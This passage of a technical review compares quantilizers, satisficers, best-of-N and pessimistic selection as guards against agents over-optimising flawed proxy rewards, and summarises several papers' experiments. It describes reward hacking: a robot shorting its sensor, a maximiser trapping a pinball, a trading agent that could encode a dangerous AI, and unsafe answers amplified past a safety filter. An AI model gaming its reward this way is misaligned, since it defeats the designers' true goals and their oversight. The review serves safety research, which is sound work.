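Choosing a complete plan at once is better than dividing the limit equally, as an example from Taylor shows. An agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games, and its score is the sum. Under D, both numbers are uniformly random. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. Such pairs make up 1/64 of D, so the expected hidden cost could be up to 64 times what it is under D. If the agent instead samples from the top 12.5% of pairs, whose sums are at least 1.5, the expected cost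 is at most 8 times what it is under D, but the average score falls from 1.875 to about 1.67.

Whether the larger ratio matters depends on how costs combine. If each decision has its own hidden cost and these costs add up, the ordinary bound applies to each decision, so the average total is at most 1/q times the average total under D. For example, if ten decisions under D have an average total cost of k, ten separate choices at q = 0.1 have an average total cost of at most 10k, even though the joint ratio is 10¹⁰. This assumption about costs would suit an agent that answers unrelated questions from different users.

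Taylor also describes a case where adding up the harm from each decision separately would be a serious mistake. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and D makes each equally likely. Another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. By choosing its trades, the system could write the code of a dangerous AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under D, so a designer who added up the harm trade by trade would conclude that the total could at most double. But D would produce the sequence that encodes the AI with probability 2^-1,000,000.

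Independent quantilizing would not normally produce such a sequence. The example shows only that the assumption about costs would permit it. In a more ordinary version of the problem, a coding agent could make several edits that are each harmless alone but together create a security flaw.

### Costs that belong to states

Taylor asked whether some assumption could be less restrictive than limiting whole sequences of decisions but safer than treating each decision separately. Kosoy offers one in extending quantilizers to Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy assumes that each state the agent visits has a hidden cost and that these costs add up over time, with later costs discounted.

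The agent then compares how much of its discounted time it spends in each state with how much a reference policy spends there. It maximises

expected proxy reward − η × largest density ratio of visited states,

where η is the average hidden cost under the reference policy. This is Taylor's worst-case calculation with visited states in place of single actions, and it again gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true value.

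Suppose an agent goes each day to either an office, where the proxy reward is 0.5, or a workshop, where it is 1, and that people choose the workshop on 10% of days. An agent that always chooses the workshop is 10¹⁰ times as likely as people to go there ten days running, but it spends only ten times as much of its time there. With η = 0.02, always choosing the workshop has a guaranteed value of 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8, compared with 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53 for copying people, so the agent always goes to the workshop. With η = 0.06, the values are 0.4 and 0.49, so it copies people. The switch happens at η = 0.05.

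In general, the best policy cannot be found just by taking a top fraction, because the agent cannot freely choose how often it visits each state. Some states lead unavoidably to others. Kosoy proves that there is a best policy that depends only on the current state if discounting is geometric, meaning that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to choose actions at random.

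The guarantee depends on what designers include in a state. In Taylor's trading example, a state that records only the latest trade cannot represent the harm. If the state includes the whole file, the reference policy almost never reaches the harmful state, so the penalty makes the agent avoid it. But that allows 2 to the power of a million possible files, so an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of states is impractical. The method also requires a known environment, although Kosoy planned to extend it to agents that learn about their environment.

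### Quantilizing when some rewards are corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that must discover which states give high rewards. In some states, the reward it observes differs from the true one. For example, a cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

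Without further assumptions, no agent can do well. For any true reward and pattern of corruption, another combination produces the same observations with the true rewards reversed, and the agent cannot tell which it faces. The shower might be the only bad place or the only good one. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most b of the S states are corrupt, and add three assumptions that make the task easier:

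- The agent can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. At least half the states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a fifth have one of at least 0.8, and so on.

Even then, a conventional agent can fail almost completely, because two corrupt states are enough to make it stay permanently in one with hardly any true reward. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly. It cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles in a state whose observed reward seems to indicate the most true reward.

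Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In the terms used for single choices, it is a satisficer that samples from a uniform D. At least (1 − δ)S states have a true reward of δ or more. In the worst case, b of the states it chooses from are worthless, so its average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − b/((1 − δ)S)].

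The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(b/S). The agent's regret, meaning the true reward per step that it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment, is then at most

1 − (1 − √(b/S))².

This is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are, so the guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common.

Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimiser seeks out. Everitt and colleagues note that randomising would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. The benefit also depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always reaches the corrupt state, whereas one that picks between the two states at random reaches it half the time.

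Most real agents cannot earn their reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues define a more general version of the quantilizer. It samples among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, and favours policies that use more states. Its guarantee is much weaker because an agent that has to travel spends little time in each rewarding state. They offer it only for theoretical purposes because it requires estimating the value of every possible fixed policy.

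The test of the simpler agent used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 |
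|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning, the conventional method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Its observed reward was about 0.92, close to that of the quantilizing agents, so observed reward alone would not have revealed the difference. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with high estimated value, did only slightly better, with a true reward of at most 0.111.

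With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to the 0.6 and 0.72 that a uniform choice among the high-scoring tiles would give. With one goal tile, a uniform choice would give 0.45, and every result is lower. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they admit the same tiles and should perform equally well. Their results differed, so the simulated agent must have departed from the simple definition in some way. The regret bound does not apply to these tests because high rewards were scarce on the grid.

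The results also varied greatly between runs. Each agent made one choice and kept to it, so with four goal tiles about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile. An agent that chose again periodically would earn the same average reward with less variation between runs. That would be better if the corrupt tile only wasted time. If a single visit did irreversible harm, choosing again would be much worse, because ten choices would raise the chance of at least one visit from 20% to 89%.

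## How the designs compare in experiments

Everitt and colleagues tested their quantilizing agent on a small grid, with a uniform D that did not come from human behaviour. Carey instead used recordings of people, and compared the quantilizers with an imitator, which copies people and ignores the proxy. The imitator is an important baseline because if copying people works just as well, ranking their behaviour by a flawed score has no benefit.

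### Quantilizers against a maximiser and an imitator

Carey took three standard test environments and gave each one a flawed proxy.

| Task | Human recordings | Proxy | True value | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: a car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Finishing in as few steps as possible | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
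| Hopper: a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Distance covered plus time before falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

The imitator was a network trained on all the recordings, and each quantilizer was a network trained on the top fraction q of them. The maximiser learned from the proxy by trial and error.

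The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey's abstract states that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this is mostly false when the baseline is the imitator.

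The paper is also inconsistent about which quantilizers Carey ran. The methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the graph of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The only quantilizer that clearly did better than imitation, at q = 0.01, is therefore outside the range given in the methods section.

Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, contrary to the pattern Carey's theory suggests. The theory gives quantilizers a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the true value there can never exceed the game score. In Hopper and the third task, the true value could be far above or below the proxy, and only imitation has a guarantee.

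This is partly because a guarantee covers the worst possible error, and Hopper's error was much milder. People whose robots leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top 1% of recordings by lean also had above-average true value. In Video Pinball, an improvement on imitation was guaranteed only if the proxy score rose enough.

The trained networks also differed from ideal quantilizers. At q = 0.01, they learned from about 38 recordings in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. An ideal quantilizer's average proxy score never falls as q shrinks. The networks for Mountain Car and Hopper behaved this way, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball. The pinball networks were therefore poor approximations of quantilizers, and their results are weak evidence about the guarantee.

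Even the Hopper agent was not a quantilizer in Taylor's sense, because at each joint it used the average of the movements its network predicted instead of drawing one at random. If half the people in some position pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the agent would not push at all, although every person did. Taylor's limit on density ratios therefore does not apply to it, and the Hopper result is better evidence for imitating people's best attempts than for the 1/q guarantee.

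### How true reward rises and falls under best-of-N

Best-of-N is closer to a quantilizer than any other method commonly used for language models. The best-known measurements of it come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these to provide the proxy rewards for models from the GPT-3 series.

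As they selected harder on the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward fitted the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

The formula implies that the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N, so the gain falls slowly as N increases past the peak. If the peak were at N = 100, the gain would not disappear until N was about 5 million, assuming the formula held that far. Choosing an N somewhat above the best value therefore does fairly little harm in this setting. It can do far more harm where a rare output is disastrous, and a smooth average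 would not show that risk.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage from over-optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence to improve the true reward, and far more to damage it, but reached a slightly higher peak. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

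Later tests of penalties had mixed results. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, but Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral teacher got worse with a larger KL budget. The rise and fall is common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

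Gao and colleagues took their "true" reward from a large network trained on human preferences. Their curves show how a smaller network's errors grow when measured against the large one, but leave out any mistakes the large network makes. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that correlations between reward models may make the results transfer poorly to real human judgements.

### Tuning the amount of selection

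If true reward has a single peak as N increases, designers can try to choose the N at that peak. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues developed a method for this, called HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Designers first collect true scores for a sample of outputs and convert the proxy scores to percentiles. They can then calculate the average true reward for any N without generating more text, because best-of-N returns an output below percentile u (as a fraction) with probability u^N.

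Suppose that outputs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy are good and all others are bad. Best-of-N returns a good output with probability 0.99^N − 0.9^N. This probability is 9% at N = 1, peaks at 71% at N = 25, and falls to 37% at N = 100 and below 1% at N = 500. At N = 25, 7% of outputs fall below the 90th percentile and 22% fall above the 99th. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would return a good output 90% of the time.

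HedgeTune also works with *soft best-of-N*, which draws N outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to zero is equivalent to sampling from D, and increasing λ brings the method closer to ordinary best-of-N. Raising λ stops improving the true reward when higher proxy scores no longer go with higher true rewards among the selected outputs, so HedgeTune looks for the λ at which the covariance between the two is zero.

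Khalaf and colleagues compared tuned soft selection with best-of-N on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Their proxy was perfect except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant lower true reward. When this flaw affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. The proxies were tested on 800 prompts, with 12,600 scored answers to each. Where best-of-N over-optimised, tuning N was enough to reach peak performance. Tuned soft selection reached the same level and did not decline at larger N. Some proxies were misleading throughout, and for these the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

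The method requires true scores, which designers usually lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more expensive reward model or a language model as the judge for this one-time calibration. The reliability of the chosen amount of selection then depends on how accurate that judge is.

### Pessimistic selection

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues explain the peak as a conflict between two effects of N. More draws make it likelier that at least one answer is good, but they also bring in rare answers that the proxy may badly overrate. If rewards run from 0 to 1, best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy by at most roughly

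C/N + ε√N,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε is the typical size of the proxy's error under D (its root mean square), and C is the comparison policy's average density ratio. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this limit is lowest near N = 160, at about 0.19. By N = 10,000 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Their alternative separates the number of draws from the strength of optimisation, which a parameter β controls:

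1. It draws N answers from D and scores them with the proxy.
2. It gives each answer the weight max[(U − cut-off)/β, 0], and sets the cut-off so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

These weights are approximately the density ratios of the policy that maximises the proxy minus a chi-squared penalty. Above the cut-off, a quantilizer's density ratio is constant, while this policy's rises linearly with the proxy and a KL-penalised policy's rises exponentially. In the three-output example from the start of the report, a β of about 0.072 makes A 1.95 times and C 2.23 times as likely as they are under D. This policy's true value is 0.878, almost the same as the best quantilizer's 0.880.

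Extra draws make the method follow this policy more closely but do not make it optimise harder. With a well-chosen β, the method's shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the numerical example, however large N becomes. Huang and colleagues prove that no method given only this information about the proxy can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The pessimistic method's advantage over best-of-N was smaller in the experiments. These used the language model Phi-3-Mini on school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU), and harder mathematics (MATH), with four reward models as proxies. Best-of-N always used 8,192 draws. The pessimistic method had higher average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gap was on GSM8K with the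 smallest reward model, where best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%.

The comparison also favours the pessimistic method because Huang and colleagues reported its best β for each combination but did not tune N. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N would do nearly as well on these tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, an ideal policy can multiply the probability of every right answer by the same factor, as a quantilizer does, so using larger factors for higher-scoring answers brings no benefit. Huang and colleagues expect the pessimistic method to have a larger advantage when quality is measured more finely, for example by grading the proof as well as the final answer.

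Yu and colleagues tested the other kind of pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate N answers per question, with N up to 512. They trained the network that detects unfamiliar answers only on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model minus penalty |
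|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The combined score did best on GSM8K. At N = 512 it was 9.6 percentage points ahead of the reward model alone. (Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, but this is a relative figure that compares their method's peak with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512.)

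The most accurate method on MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. As in two of Carey's three tasks, using the flawed proxy did more harm than good. A heavier penalty would have helped on these tasks, but designers would not have known that without correct answers to check against.

The penalty may partly have detected answers in the wrong format. In one example, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long, incorrect and missing the final line that the prompt required. The penalty moved it to 996th. Wrong answers in the usual format would be harder to catch. The detector also worked slightly worse when its predictions were more accurate, apparently because it then predicted unusual answers well too. Yu and colleagues' main experiments do not include Huang and colleagues'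 method, so they do not show which kind of pessimism works better.

### When a flawed filter contaminates the trusted set

Developers often combine a threshold with best-of-N. A safety model rejects answers that score too low, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. This is a satisficer for safety and an approximate quantilizer for reward. The new trusted distribution, which the system then selects from, includes any unsafe answers that the safety model fails to reject.

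In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) distinguish this contamination from the amplification that follows. If 1% of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, best-of-100 returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99%. They prove that the filter and the reward model can both have arbitrarily small average errors and still fail in this way if N is large enough.

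They tested the combination on 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a separate classifier judged whether those that passed were unsafe. The table shows how often the system returned an unsafe answer when at least one answer passed the filter.

| Reward model | N = 1 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|
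| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The filter and the answers were identical in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from how the reward models ranked the answers that passed. With Beaver at N = 256, only 1.6% of cases had no safe answer left to choose. In another 11.7%, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one scored higher.

The rate of unsafe choices rose much less with Beaver than the worst case allows. If 9.1% of the answers are unsafe and selection can make each answer up to N times as likely, the upper limit on that rate reaches 100% at N = 11. The actual rate had risen by only about half at N = 256. The limit was a poor forecast here, although the rate could still climb at larger N.

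Wachi and colleagues also applied chi-squared restraint to the answers that passed. With Beaver, this kept the rate of unsafe answers closer to its starting level. But with Skywork, the restrained method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork was good at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones, and restraint prevented the system from making full use of that ranking by keeping it close to a distribution that included unsafe answers.

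The classifier that judged safety can be wrong, and the experiment covered only independent samples that the system filtered once. An agent that revises its plan in response to the scores could find the filter's mistakes much faster.

### Satisficers against quantilizers

No published experiment appears to compare a satisficer directly with a quantilizer on the same task. The experiments on SITAlign and aspiration-based Q-learning compare them with other methods. Everitt and colleagues' agent combines the two designs, as does Wachi and colleagues' control condition, which returns a random answer that has passed the filter.

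A useful experiment would set the threshold so that a fraction q of the base distribution D passes, then compare a quantilizer with satisficers that choose among the passing actions by other rules, such as taking the one that requires the least effort. Any difference in results would come from the selection rule. Testing several values of q would show whether the difference grows as passing actions become rarer.

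Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates how several methods would behave in a simple example with five possible outputs, whose probabilities under D range from 0.5 to 0.005. Sampling from D gives an average true value of 0.309. When the proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, the true value peaks at about 0.666 with a KL penalty and 0.680 with best-of-N, then falls with both methods as optimisation increases.

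Wahi does not include a quantilizer or a satisficer, but their results can be calculated from the same figures. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 gets 0.793. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 accepts the same three outputs, and if it chooses among them with equal probability, it gets 0.467. The quantilizer does better because it rarely chooses the two overrated outputs.

The advantage disappears when the proxy overrates the most common output instead of rare ones. The KL-penalised policy and best-of-N then get worse as they optimise harder, and the quantilizer with q = 0.2 always picks the overrated output, which has a true value of zero. The average hidden cost k is 0.45 in this case, compared with 0.023 for the rare flaw. Designers who knew k could use Taylor's worst-case rule, which gives q = 0.2 for the rare flaw and a policy very close to imitation for the common one.

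| Test | Designs compared | Task | What did best | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Quantilizer, Q-learning | Grid with one corrupt tile | Quantilizer | Whether satisficing and quantilizing differ, since the agent does both |
| Carey | Quantilizers, imitator, maximiser | Mountain Car, Video Pinball | Imitator | How an ideal quantilizer would do |
| Carey | Quantilizers, imitator, maximiser | Hopper | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Whether the 1/q guarantee helped, since the agent averaged its actions |
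| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-N, reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty | Following written instructions | Reinforcement learning, by a small margin at the peak | How well the results match human judgements |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Best-of-N, soft best-of-N | Answers scored by a larger reward model | Tuned selection | How to tune without true scores |
| Huang and colleagues | Best-of-N, chi-squared pessimism | GSM8K, MMLU, MATH | Pessimism in 8 of 12 cases, often within the margin of error | Whether it beats best-of-N with a tuned N |
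| Yu and colleagues | Reward model, unfamiliarity penalty, both | GSM8K | Both together | Whether it beats chi-squared pessimism |
| Yu and colleagues | Reward model, unfamiliarity penalty, both | MATH-500, BigBench-Hard | Penalty alone | How to tell beforehand that the reward model will mislead |
| Wachi and colleagues | Best-of-N and chi-squared restraint after a safety filter | Harmful prompts | Restraint with Beaver, best-of-N with Skywork | What happens with agents that adapt to the scores |
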